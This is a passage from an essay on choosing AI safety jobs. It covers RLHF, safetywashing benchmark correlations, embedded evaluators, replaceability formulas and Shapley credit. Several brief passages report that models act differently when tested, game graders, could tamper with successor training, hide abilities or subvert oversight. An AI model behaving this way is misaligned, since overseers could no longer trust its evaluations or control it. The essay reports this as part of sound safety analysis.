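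The two narrowed their disagreement. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, of which $10 billion was 2 to 5 per cent, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka thought eight to sixteen. Christiano guessed, wildly by his own account, that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought it forward by perhaps a few days. When another commenter argued that the work must have been neutral if others would have done it anyway, Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters. That is true, but it applies to the commercial benefits as much as to the safety gain.

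Critics also doubt the safety gain. They worry that RLHF removes behaviour that looks bad and leaves behaviour that only looks good, so developers feel safer than they are. Christiano answers that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or with deliberately weak judges, and that this makes realistic failures easier to study. The objection he finds most compelling is that researchers could have waited, because most of the research that was supposed to build on RLHF didn't work well with models of GPT-3's size. He had underestimated the size it needed by a factor of about a hundred.

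This evidence shows more clearly that RLHF sped up AI development than that it improved safety. The method made models easier to control, but companies also wanted that for commercial reasons. Its distinctive safety benefit was meant to come from the harder research it made possible, but it led to a saleable product first. Anyone whose work is valuable mainly because it enables later safety work should ask how soon that later work could succeed, and who will profit in the meantime.

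### When a safety score mostly measures ability

RLHF raises the broader question of how much of what researchers count as progress on safety would have come anyway from making models more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *Safetywashing*. They took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics, reasoning and medical questions, and used a standard statistical method to combine them into one number per model. That number captured about 71 per cent of the variation between the models. They then compared the models' ranking by ability with their ranking on various safety tests. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to score as less safe.

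| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly (used in research on supervising very capable models) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats people alike whatever their age, gender or race | 33% |
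| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts that people wrote to get round its safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's own opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that would help make biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. By that standard, the first four safety tests in the table more or less measure ability. Ren and colleagues found the same for around half of the safety tests they examined. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in ability as a gain in safety, whether or not the person means to mislead.

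A researcher who spends a year raising a model's score on TruthfulQA may only reach the score that next year's larger model would have reached without her. In that case she has added little safety, and if she raised the score by making the model more accurate in general, she has also helped speed up AI progress. Work on the tests at the bottom of the table is more promising. More capable models flatter users more and know more about weapons, so a researcher can't expect these problems to go away by themselves.

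The study can't show whether a particular piece of research is worthwhile, because it compares different models with each other, while many researchers try to make one model safer without changing its ability. A low correlation with ability also doesn't show that a test measures anything important. The study leaves out interpretability and the detection of hidden backdoors because those areas had no well-established tests. Its conclusion that alignment theory is a "counterproductive paradigm" goes well beyond what correlations can show. The models are now old, and a test's correlation with ability can change. Ren and colleagues suspect that one test of resistance to trick questions measured something other than ability in earlier models but had since become a test of ability.

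Researchers have since found another reason to distrust good scores. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises joint work with OpenAI showing that models behave differently when they know they are being tested or overseen. The two organisations also found that models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over what the user asked for as reinforcement learning continues. So a researcher who reports a better safety score in 2026 has to rule out that the score rose because the model became more capable or learned to recognise the test.

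### Which effect dominates in which job

The most detailed published advice on particular roles is the 80,000 Hours guide, and much of it is out of date. 80,000 Hours published it in June 2023, rewrote it substantially in August 2024, and has made only a few changes since. It draws on three surveys of people 80,000 Hours considers experts. For the first, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people with a range of views whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to jobs that also advance capabilities. Eleven replied, and they disagreed. The guide gives no figures from the two later surveys. The surveys collected thoughtful opinions from a small group that 80,000 Hours picked itself. They are good evidence that informed people disagree, but they don't help much in deciding who is right. 80,000 Hours also discloses in the guide that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to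 Anthropic's president.

**Security** is the easiest case. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful models from theft is beneficial however responsible the company is. A thief gets the model without the developer's safeguards and without paying to train it. Good security protects the company's commercial lead, but it also slows down whoever would have stolen the model. The safety gain almost certainly outweighs any speedup in AI development.

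**Evaluations** of dangerous abilities do little to speed up AI development unless developers use the tests to train their models. But evaluations only improve safety if somebody acts on a bad result, so the most useful question for a candidate to ask is what happened the last time the team found something alarming. If the company has never delayed or changed a release because of the team's findings, most of the safety gain has to come from warning the public.

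**Interpretability** research could reveal that a model is hiding its aims, and could also help engineers find out why a product fails. Both effects are probably small so far. The safety gain is probably larger, because engineers usually have quicker ways to improve a model, such as changing the training and measuring what happens. But that gain depends on someone finding the hidden aim, convincing colleagues that it is real and then knowing what to do about it.

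**Alignment research** varies the most. Christiano's default view is that safety researchers add little to the pace of AI, because there are few of them and they aren't trying to speed it up. RLHF is a large exception. A researcher can ask whether the company's product team would pay for the same result. If it would, her work does speed up AI, and the company probably has enough reason to do it without her. Christiano prefers research into rare failures with very high stakes, cases where a model seems to have information that its answers leave out, and deliberately creating small examples of the failures people fear. Customers have less reason to pay for most of that, so the safety gain is more likely to outweigh the speed-up.

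The effect of a **policy** job depends on whom the policy binds. Someone who writes and enforces a company's own rules for releasing models can both lower the risk and slow the company down. A company lobbyist helps write the rules for her own employer and its competitors, a conflict of interest that 80,000 Hours also points out. Her effect will be about as good or bad as her employer's aims. Policy staff in governments and think tanks do little to speed up AI. The main danger is that they help create a bad rule, or one that reassures people without protecting them.

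**Capabilities research** mostly speeds up AI. The guide ranks this work by how much it accelerates AI. Training larger models on more data comes first, better algorithms and data may also matter a great deal, and work after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, matters least. This ranking is now outdated. In September 2024, a month after the guide's update, OpenAI released o1, which improved largely through reinforcement learning after the main training run, and other companies soon did the same. Someone who takes a "post-training" job because the guide calls such work less harmful may now be joining one of the teams that accelerate AI the most.

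**Sales and operations** jobs each speed up AI only a little, but few of them improve safety in their own right, so whether they reduce or add to risk depends mostly on whether the employer does. 80,000 Hours advises people to avoid these jobs, as well as capabilities jobs, unless they trust the company enough to "feel awesome" about it. It allows for exceptions, such as an operations manager who helps a safety team work with the rest of the company.

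Job titles are an unreliable guide to how a role affects safety and AI progress. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies steering applicants for safety roles towards other roles. Someone who takes a job because they expect it to improve safety should write out again how the work would do that whenever the work changes.

### The case that safety research inside the companies does harm

Some people think that even the best of these jobs make things worse. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (Remmelt, 2024) gives four reasons for thinking that safety researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do net harm. Other engineers are making the models more complex, and connecting them to more of the world, faster than anyone can invent general methods of containing them. The safety researchers' work helps the company build better products, and their findings about dangerous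 abilities can give colleagues ideas for new ones. Managers under competitive pressure can reassign them to work they never agreed to do. Having a safety team also makes the company look responsible, which helps it recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and win customers.

Derek Shiller asked in reply whether it would be better if nobody at these companies worked on safety. He thought it was far from obvious that the work is merely ceremonial. Even if it were, he argued, it would be good to have safety researchers who know what is happening inside, eat lunch with the people building the models, and could become whistleblowers. Remmelt agreed that whistleblowing would change his conclusion but saw little sign that it would happen. He would also support safety staff who limited the models to narrower uses, as engineers do with other machines. Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours rejected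 the argument altogether, and thought that even some non-safety jobs at the companies could be the best next step for some people.

Shiller's question is about removing every safety team, while a job-seeker is deciding about one job. This difference weakens Remmelt's fourth reason, because a company gets most of the good publicity from having a safety team at all. One more junior researcher adds little to it, although a famous one may add a lot. If the first reason is correct, the safety gain is close to zero, and the job is harmful overall only if it also adds risk. It could do so by helping products, which depends on the research, or through reassignment, which depends on the employer. For reassignment, Remmelt offers only a second-hand report, which Remmelt admits is unconfirmed, that Google managers had made DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their time on the company's Gemini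 model. The argument is strong against alignment research that makes a better product and fairly weak against work on security or dangerous abilities.

Remmelt's complaint about job adverts had more success. The 80,000 Hours job board had listed posts in IT support, product management and prompt engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic among those it had "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems. 80,000 Hours removed two of the jobs Remmelt had criticised and restored accidentally deleted links to its own warnings. It kept its general policy, so a listing there doesn't mean the job's main effect is on safety.

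### What insiders can use and outsiders can't

Most arguments for doing safety work inside a company rest on its better access to computing power and to models, including partly trained ones. An insider can also take results directly to the team that trains the model, while an outsider has to hope that somebody at the company will read her paper and act on it.

The value of working inside an AI company depends on the research. Studying how dishonesty develops during training requires the company's own records and a great deal of computing power, but theoretical work requires neither, and many experiments work well enough on models that anyone can download. AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, began at Redwood Research, a nonprofit, and the companies took it up later. A job at one of these companies also doesn't guarantee computing power. In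 2024 several senior members of OpenAI's "superalignment" team left, reportedly in part because they never got the 20 per cent of the company's computing power it had publicly promised them. A candidate should ask how much computing power the team actually used last year.

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this can be too late, because a misaligned model could do serious damage while only the company is using it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Testing the model also can't reveal the many risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. And the model may behave well because it knows it is being tested.

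Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company but for someone else, are meant to close this gap. Anthropic began giving a team from METR employee-like access in October 2026. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Outsiders can examine that material and report their conclusions. Anthropic also holds that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess, which removes one conflict of interest that the company's own employees have. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal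 AI Tools* (2026).

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could accelerate other developers. That worry is legitimate, since an evaluator who publishes a company's methods also adds to the speed-up. But the redactions mean that readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR did secure the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the missing evidence.

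OpenAI's version is more limited. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert their own training or oversight, or that of their successors. They may publicly describe the agreed limits on their access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to game the grading. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the scheme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise,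 but thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and gives it credit for acting voluntarily.

These arrangements weaken the old argument that you have to work for a frontier company to see what it is doing. An embedded evaluator can now see much of what an employee sees, at least at Anthropic, while doing very little to speed up AI development. She can't change the model herself, so her effect on safety depends on other people acting on her findings. Her job may also be less secure. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced a similar partnership with the consultancy Accenture in September, acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way of paying for them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. A candidate should find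 out who pays the evaluator, and whether the company could end the arrangement after a critical report.

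## What would happen if someone else took the job

A job's direct effect includes things that somebody else would have done in your place. *Replaceability* (2012), an early blog post on the subject, gives the usual example of a surgeon. She performs two life-saving operations a week, 45 weeks a year, from the age of 25 to 70, and saves about 4,000 lives. Suppose she retires at 47 instead. Her colleagues work a little more until the hospital hires a replacement, and other surgeons save nearly all of the 2,000 people she would have operated on.

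The replaceability argument is that your counterfactual impact in any job is usually smaller than your direct effect. Some people have concluded from this that a good job isn't worth taking, and others that a harmful job does no harm. Neither conclusion follows without an estimate of how much smaller the counterfactual impact is.

### How the argument developed

Benjamin Todd's master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012), argues that comparing yourself with the person who would replace you captures only part of the effect of taking a job. If you turned the job down, your replacement would take it, someone else would fill the job your replacement would otherwise have had, and so on down a chain. A full analysis adds up the effect of every step.

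*Replaceability* (Christiano, 2013) treats replacement as a labour market problem. A newcomer slightly increases the number of people willing to do a job, which slightly lowers the wage. Employers then hire a few more people, and some existing workers leave. How much extra work gets done depends on how strongly each side responds to the wage. If workers respond four times as strongly as employers, each newcomer adds only a fifth of a worker to the total. Christiano thought workers respond very strongly in most industries, so a newcomer would add little. But the workers who leave then affect other industries in the same way. He came to think that someone who chooses a job for altruistic reasons mainly shifts, very slightly, which kinds of work the whole labour force is willing to do. He also noted that this doesn't hold for jobs nobody else would consider.

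The philosopher William MacAskill gives the best-known version in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). He imagines a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week at a charity. If the next candidate would save nine, Sophie would save only one more life a week by taking the job. He argues that she would usually do more good by earning a high salary and giving much of it away, because whoever took the high-paying job in her place would probably donate very little. He also defends some well-paid jobs at harmful companies on similar grounds, which raises moral questions that these calculations can't settle.

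MacAskill's example makes charity workers look more replaceable than he assumed elsewhere. In the example, nine tenths of the benefit of Sophie's charity job would have happened without her. When he estimated how much better donating would be for a typical graduate, he guessed that half would. The charity job is worth five times as much under the second figure, and he had no data for either.

By 2015 Todd thought the argument was doing damage. Writing for 80,000 Hours, he still considered it sound, but stressed that it shows only that your impact is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller. If your true impact is half what it appears to be, a large benefit or harm is still large. He admitted that 80,000 Hours had sometimes suggested that direct impact is typically almost nothing, and had used this as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. He apologised, worried that the organisation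 had put people off valuable jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours.

Nobody has replaced the old rule of thumb with a reliable number. A commenter on *Replaceability arguments are overblown* guessed that the job market multiplies your impact by between 0.2 and 0.8. By that guess, your contribution isn't negligible, but the range is too wide to help you choose between two reasonable jobs. Choosing between them requires looking at the details of each job.

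### The formula

An estimate for one job needs four effects and a probability. Reductions in risk count as positive and increases as negative, in microdooms or any other unit.

- D_you is your direct effect in the job, and A_you is your effect in your best other job.
- D_next is the next candidate's direct effect in the job, and A_next is their effect if they don't get it.
- p is the chance that the next candidate fills the post if you decline.

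If you accept, the world gets your work in the job and the next candidate's work somewhere else:

D_you + A_next

If you decline, you go to your other job. The next candidate fills the post with probability p, and otherwise it stays empty and they work somewhere else:

A_you + p × D_next + (1 − p) × A_next

Your counterfactual impact is the difference between the two:

Impact = (D_you − A_you) − p × (D_next − A_next)

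The term p × D_next is the replacement effect, and p × A_next is displacement. People often subtract the replacement effect but forget to add displacement back.

Suppose, for simplicity, that you would do 10 units of good in a safety job and none otherwise. The next candidate would do 8 units in the job or 5 elsewhere, and there is a 90% chance they would fill the post if you declined. If you ignore replacement, your impact is 10. Subtracting the replacement effect (90% of 8, or 7.2) leaves 2.8. Adding back displacement, the good they do elsewhere because you took the job (90% of 5, or 4.5), brings your impact to 7.3.

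A strong runner-up isn't necessarily a reason to turn the job down. If they are committed to reducing catastrophic risk and have other good options, most of their work will still get done if you take the job. You are much easier to replace if the runner-up would leave the field without this job.

The difficult number is A_next, because the runner-up may displace somebody too. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a software developer who takes a job at charity A. The runner-up goes to charity B instead, and the person B would have hired goes to charity C, where they replace someone who wasn't really qualified. Here is the chain with some invented numbers:

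| Charity | Good done if you take the job at A | Good done if you decline |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 (you) | 8 (the runner-up) |
| B | 7 (the runner-up) | 6 (B's next choice) |
| C | 5 (B's next choice) | 4 (the unqualified person) |
| Total | 22 | 18 |

You make a difference of 4. Comparing yourself only with the runner-up would give 2, which is too low because it leaves out the improvements at B and C. Adding all 7 units of the runner-up's work at B would give 9, which is far too high because somebody else would have done 6 of them. The right value for A_next is 2, the amount by which the two other charities improve. A_you should be calculated the same way, since you would probably displace someone in your other job too.

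### Harmful jobs and careful people

Now suppose the job is capabilities work, in which you would do 10 units of harm and the next candidate would do 8. Neither of you would affect the risk without the job, and p is still 0.9. Your impact is −10 + 7.2, or −2.8. Those 2.8 units come from the chance that the post would have stayed empty and from the extra harm you would do because you are better at the work than the next candidate. An able person should therefore be especially wary of saying that someone else would do the harm anyway.

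The answer can be different if you would do the job more safely than the next candidate, for example by insisting on testing a training method before using it on the largest model. If you would do 4 units of harm and the next candidate would do 8, and the chance that the company would find someone else is p = 0.9, your impact is −4 + 7.2, a benefit of 3.2. At p = 0.5, the benefit is zero. With both alternatives at zero, a careful person breaks even when p equals their own harm divided by the next candidate's. Someone only slightly more careful, who would do 7 units of harm instead of 8, has a net benefit only if p is above 0.875.

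This is roughly the position of the safety researchers Benton describes, who fear leaving the work to less conscientious people. The calculation supports them only if those people would fill their posts and would do less damage elsewhere. The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the less careful candidate, after losing the job to you, joins a rival company and does 6 units of harm there. Your impact is then −4 − 0.9 × (−8 + 6), or −2.2, because most of the harm you prevented at one company happens at the other. The benefit of keeping them out remains if the post you took was unusually dangerous, for instance because it came with authority over releases, and the rival has no similar post to offer.

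The calculation also assumes that the company is filling a fixed number of posts. A fast-growing company may instead hire every engineer who passes its tests. In that case, accepting the job doesn't displace anyone, so p is close to zero, and the careful engineer does 4 units of harm while the ordinary one does 10. Before assuming that someone else would take a capabilities job, a candidate should ask whether the team has one vacancy or is hiring as many people as it can find.

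### How employers cope when someone disappears

An employer can't both fill a vacancy and leave it empty to compare the results. Economists have approximated this comparison by studying unexpected deaths, which remove workers for reasons that have little to do with how the employer is doing.

*How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) used German social security records to study about 34,000 deaths at firms with fewer than 30 employees. It left out workers who had been in hospital or off sick for a long time in the previous five years, and compared each firm with a similar one where nobody had died that year. In the first year after a death, firms had on average 0.34 fewer workers than they would otherwise have had. In the second year they had 0.12 fewer, and after that there was no detectable gap.

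Over the two years, the firm lost a little under half a year of one person's work. For a four-year job, that would put p at almost 0.9. This conversion is rough because some of the workers would have left anyway, but it shows that p depends on how long a period you consider. The chance that someone is doing the work may be very low next month even if it is high in three years. A delay matters more when the work has a deadline, such as testing a model before the company releases it.

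Someone who fills a post may also not fully replace the person who left. Jäger and colleagues found that after losing a worker, firms raised the pay of the remaining workers by about 0.6 per cent, and those workers became slightly more likely to stay. A firm that could hire an equally good outsider would have no reason to pay insiders more. From this, the researchers estimated that replacing a worker costs between 65 and 278 per cent of that worker's annual pay, whereas employer surveys typically put the cost of hiring and training at about one month's pay. The researchers' estimates depend on a model of how firms set wages, but they also include costs that a manager answering a survey might forget, such as the time a newcomer takes to learn how the firm works.

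A small safety nonprofit is about the size of these firms, but its staff are not very similar, since the most common qualification in Germany is an apprenticeship. The study's results for highly educated workers are too imprecise to be useful. More importantly for someone considering an offer, a worker who dies takes years of knowledge about the firm with them, a loss that doesn't occur when an applicant declines. So the study probably overstates how hard it is to replace an applicant whose skills are as common as those of the workers in the study. But experienced safety researchers are scarce, which makes them harder to replace.

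### What happens to a research field

Research depends more on particular people, so inventors and scientists may be a better guide to AI than the average German worker. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) followed the collaborators of 4,714 American inventors who died at 60 or younger. They compared them with the collaborators of living inventors who were the same age as those who died and had applied for the same number of patents. Eight years after the deaths, the collaborators of the dead inventors were earning 4 per cent less than the comparison group, and their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was 15 per cent lower.

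The effect was larger for people who had worked together closely. Jaravel and colleagues also looked at inventors who had shared an employer with the dead person but had never invented anything with them, and concluded that disruption to the firm couldn't explain the loss. Their evidence suggests that a partnership becomes more valuable as people gain experience of working together, and that its value doesn't come mainly from a lucky match at the start. This is good news for someone who wants to turn down an offer, because they have no partnership with the team to lose, and the next candidate will build up the same kind of experience. But it is a reason to be more cautious about leaving a team after several years.

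Losing a famous scientist can help other researchers. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 leading life scientists who died while still active. They sorted papers into narrow subfields by content and compared more than 3,000 subfields that had lost one of these scientists with about 31,000 similar ones that hadn't. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. The newcomers' papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

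The smaller percentage represents more papers than the larger one because collaborators had been writing only about 11 per cent of the papers. Within five years, the newcomers had fully made up for the collaborators' lost work. They may not have made up for the star's own lost work, because the economists didn't count the star's papers. The count also leaves out what the newcomers would have published in the fields they came from, which is A_next in the formula. The best explanation Azoulay and colleagues found is that outsiders hesitate to challenge a leading figure, rather than that stars use their control of money or journals to keep people out.

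*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Wang and Graff Zivin, 2010), an earlier study of 112 stars, covered only their collaborators and found that the collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by a lasting 5 to 8 per cent after the star died. The later study shows that a star's estimated impact depends heavily on whose output you count, so the collaborators' decline alone doesn't show that stars are irreplaceable. Someone estimating the impact of a prominent safety researcher should likewise ask which ideas other people aren't pursuing because of her, as well as whom she helps.

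The economists warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure. AI safety is much younger and smaller than the life sciences. If a leading researcher left a neglected topic, few outsiders might be ready to take it up. Frontier AI research also needs expensive computing power, and a newcomer with a good idea can't use a company's chips just because a leading researcher has left. The lesson applies best to theoretical work and experiments on models anyone can download.

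George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied the opposite kind of shock, an increase in the number of scientists. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its mathematicians moved to the United States, and they were much stronger in some branches of mathematics than in others. Borjas and Doran compared American mathematicians whose work overlapped with Soviet specialities to those whose work didn't. The first group published less afterwards and more often moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. The newcomers' work made up for the lost output, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that it greatly increased total output.

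This would be expected if the number of jobs and journal pages hardly grew. AI safety could have the same problem if a shortage of funding or experienced supervisors limits hiring, since another good researcher would then mostly displace someone else. But the field has been growing, and donors can pay for new posts, which mathematics departments in the 1990s often couldn't do. If a funder creates a post because a newcomer arrives, that person's p is close to zero, so they keep nearly all of the direct effect.

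### Guessing who the next candidate is

How hard you are to replace depends on how much worse the second-best applicant is than the best. That gap can be large even when many people apply, if the applicants are very unequal.

Suppose an employer can rank 100 applicants perfectly. If their ability follows an exponential distribution, in which very high values quickly become rare, the best applicant will on average be 5.2 times as good as the typical one and the runner-up 4.2 times as good, so the runner-up would achieve about 81 per cent as much as the best. With 1,000 applicants this rises to 87 per cent. If ability instead follows a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 2, in which extreme values are much more common, the runner-up would achieve only half as much as the best, whether there are 100 applicants or 1,000. If a tenth of safety researchers do nine tenths of the good, as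 suggested earlier they might, the distribution is very unequal and a few people would be hard to replace.

Real employers can't rank people perfectly. The candidate who comes first after two interviews and a test task may have been lucky, so the true gap between candidates is probably smaller than the gap in their scores. Employers also don't rank applicants by their effect on catastrophic risk, so an offer is good evidence that you would be better for the employer, but not that you would be better for the world. For example, a company may prefer you because you write code faster, and in a job with a large speed-up that could make D_you worse than D_next.

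Small differences in skill can still matter a great deal. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* gives the example of a fundraiser who persuades a new donor to give $1 million, when a slightly less skilled colleague would have got nothing. Safety work has similar thresholds. An evaluator who is just good enough to notice that a model is hiding its abilities may affect the model's release, when a slightly less skilled evaluator would have missed the problem and had no effect.

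A job that requires rare skills may stay empty if you don't take it. According to the same forum post, a machine-learning expert who is willing to work for a government or a small charity can probably find a job nobody else would have filled, which fits Bengio's complaint that nonprofits lack people. AI safety is a small field, so a job that requires, say, experience of both chip design and arms-control agreements can't have many qualified candidates. An entry-level programming job at a famous company has many more. As a starting guess, p might be 0.9 or higher for the job at the famous company and 0.5 for the specialised one, but asking the employer a few questions will improve both estimates.

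80,000 Hours suggests asking the employer what they would do if they couldn't hire you. This is useful, but a manager who wants you to accept has a reason to say that nobody else comes close. Questions about past hiring are better, such as how long the team's last vacancy stayed open, whether the organisation appointed the runner-up or advertised again when its first choice declined, and what previous runners-up went on to do. If you turn down an offer, you can also check who got the job. One case won't tell you much, but people in a small field could learn a lot by sharing their answers.

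### When the replacement is an AI system

The studies of deaths all ended before AI systems could do research. Claude now leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI development tasks, according to Calvin's list. If you decline a job at a company like this, the existing team may do the work with more AI agents instead of hiring someone else.

When AI agents can do the work well, p is higher and the vacancy is shorter. A manager who can't find a programmer for a project may have agents do it that afternoon. Your impact then comes largely from doing the work better or sooner than they would. Running experiments a year before a new AI system could run them is still valuable if the results influence a decision made during that year, but much less so if nobody will use them until later.

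Displacement changes as well, because when a person does an AI agent's work, the chips the agent would have used become available for something else. If the company would use them to develop a stronger model, A_next is negative. Suppose you would do 10 units of good, and agents would certainly do 6 in your place. If the chips have no other important use, your impact is 4. If freeing them would do 2 units of harm by speeding up AI, your impact is only 2. For the same reason, a person's routine safety work is less valuable at a company that is short of computing power.

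On the other hand, AI agents can widen the gap between two human candidates. If each candidate would direct a group of agents that makes them five times as productive, D_you becomes 50 and D_next becomes 40. With everything else as in the simple example without displacement, your impact rises from 2.8 to 14. A person who chooses slightly better research questions now applies that advantage to many experiments. In capabilities work, the larger output multiplies the harm in the same way.

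Some jobs exist partly because they need a human. A company that worries its model may be hiding misaligned aims can't safely have copies of that model investigate, and even a different model may share its faults. A regulator needs someone who can be questioned and held responsible for a judgement. An employee can also refuse an order or report wrongdoing outside the company, and a company might train its AI agents not to. In such jobs, D_next for an AI system could be far below that of a mediocre human, even if the system is faster and knows more.

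A team's direct experience is more useful than a general forecast of AI capabilities for judging how much of a job AI agents would do if the candidate didn't take it. The candidate could ask the team which of last month's tasks agents completed, how much checking they needed, and what the team would hand over to them if it remained one person short. If the team would hand over most of the job, the candidate should estimate the value of the rest. The job may also change within a year, so a low estimate for a routine role doesn't rule out joining a team that will let the candidate move on to work that agents do badly.

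### Who gets the credit when people work together

The formula estimates one person's impact, assuming that no one else's decisions change except the replacements'. Adding up these estimates for several people can give absurd totals.

Suppose a project would do 10 units of good but needs two people. If either leaves, the project fails, so each has a counterfactual impact of 10. Together they appear to have done 20 units of good, twice what the project achieved. Now suppose either person could have finished the project alone. If one leaves, nothing is lost, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, and together they appear to have done no good, even though the project still did 10 units.

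Each figure correctly measures how much would be lost if that one person left. The Shapley value divides the credit so that the shares add up to the total. A person's share is the amount they add when they join the project, averaged over every order in which people could join one at a time. If the project needs both people, the first to join adds nothing and the second adds 10. If either person would be enough, the first adds 10 and the second adds nothing. Each person comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 5 in both cases.

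The method also works for people who aren't equally scarce. Suppose a test of a dangerous model needs one specialist evaluator and either of two engineers. The evaluator adds 10 whenever at least one engineer arrives before her, which happens in two thirds of the orders. Each engineer adds 10 in only one order out of six, when the evaluator arrives first and that engineer arrives second.

| What the project needs | Counterfactual impact | Sum of those impacts | Shapley values |
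|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two people | 10 each | 20 | 5 each |
| Either of two people | 0 each | 0 | 5 each |
| An evaluator and either of two engineers | Evaluator 10, engineers 0 each | 10 | Evaluator 6.7, engineers 1.7 each |

In general, for a group of n people, person i's Shapley value is the sum, over every group S that doesn't include i, of

[s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [value with S and i − value with S alone]

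where s is the number of people in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the people in S arrive before i. The second is what i adds at that point. The calculation needs a value for every possible group, so it quickly becomes impractical for a whole company or field.

Counterfactual impact is the right guide for a person deciding alone, provided they know what the others will do. If a project worth 10 units needs both you and a colleague who is committed to it, your Shapley value is 5. Comparing that with a job worth 7 would favor leaving, but leaving would make the world 3 units worse off. If either of you could do the project alone, your Shapley value would still be 5, which would favor staying over taking a job worth 3. But your colleague would complete the project without you, so leaving would make the world 3 units better off.

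This calculation can go wrong when several people make it at once. Suppose two people work on a project that does 10 units of good and needs them both, and each could do 6 units alone somewhere else. Each compares 10 with 6 and stays, but they would do 12 units in total if both left. Now suppose either could run the project alone, and each could do 3 units in another job. Each expects the other to keep the project going, so both leave, and they do 6 units in total instead of 10. The best result is 13, with one staying and one leaving.

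If they used Shapley values, the first pair would correctly leave, but both members of the second pair would wrongly stay on the project. So Shapley values don't solve coordination problems in general. People who can talk to each other should compare the totals for their joint plans, which would take the two pairs a few minutes. If they can't agree, they can at least decide one after the other, so that the second person knows what the first has done.

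Shapley values are more useful for dividing a prize, or for reporting several organisations' achievements without double counting. Suppose a nonprofit discovers a dangerous ability in an AI model, a company researcher persuades managers to take it seriously, and a policy team gets the release delayed. If all three steps were necessary, each group can truthfully say that the delay would not have happened without it. A donor who adds up their reports will count three delays. Shapley values avoid this by giving each group a third of the credit, but they don't show what would happen if the donor stopped funding one of them. To decide whether to keep funding a group, the donor needs to know the grant's counterfactual impact, which depends partly on the chance that another donor would replace it.

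The earlier average of ten microdooms per career also shares out credit, so it doesn't tell a newcomer how much difference they would make by joining. A thousand people studying the same problem could have a large total effect even though any one of them could leave without much loss. A person with a skill that several projects are waiting for could add far more than the average. The average is useful for checking whether an estimate is plausibly sized, but a job decision should use the formula, applied to the actual vacancy and the likely next candidate.

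## Whether staff change a company more by staying or by leaving

The replacement formula treats the employer's behaviour as fixed, but many safety researchers take a job hoping to change that behaviour, by arguing against a dangerous release from inside or, if that fails, by resigning and telling the public why. One good argument at the right meeting could lower catastrophic risk by more than years of research, so this kind of influence needs its own estimate.

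### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Exit hurts the organisation but doesn't tell its managers what is wrong, whereas voice does tell them but is easier to ignore. Managers have most reason to listen to someone who might leave and whom they would miss. Loyalty helps by keeping people around long enough to complain, but someone who would never leave has little bargaining power.

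Hirschman got the idea from Nigeria, where lorries had begun to compete with a badly run state railway. The competition didn't improve the railway. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railway lost its best critics, and public money made up for the lost income. An AI company with eager investors is in a similar position when a few worried researchers resign.

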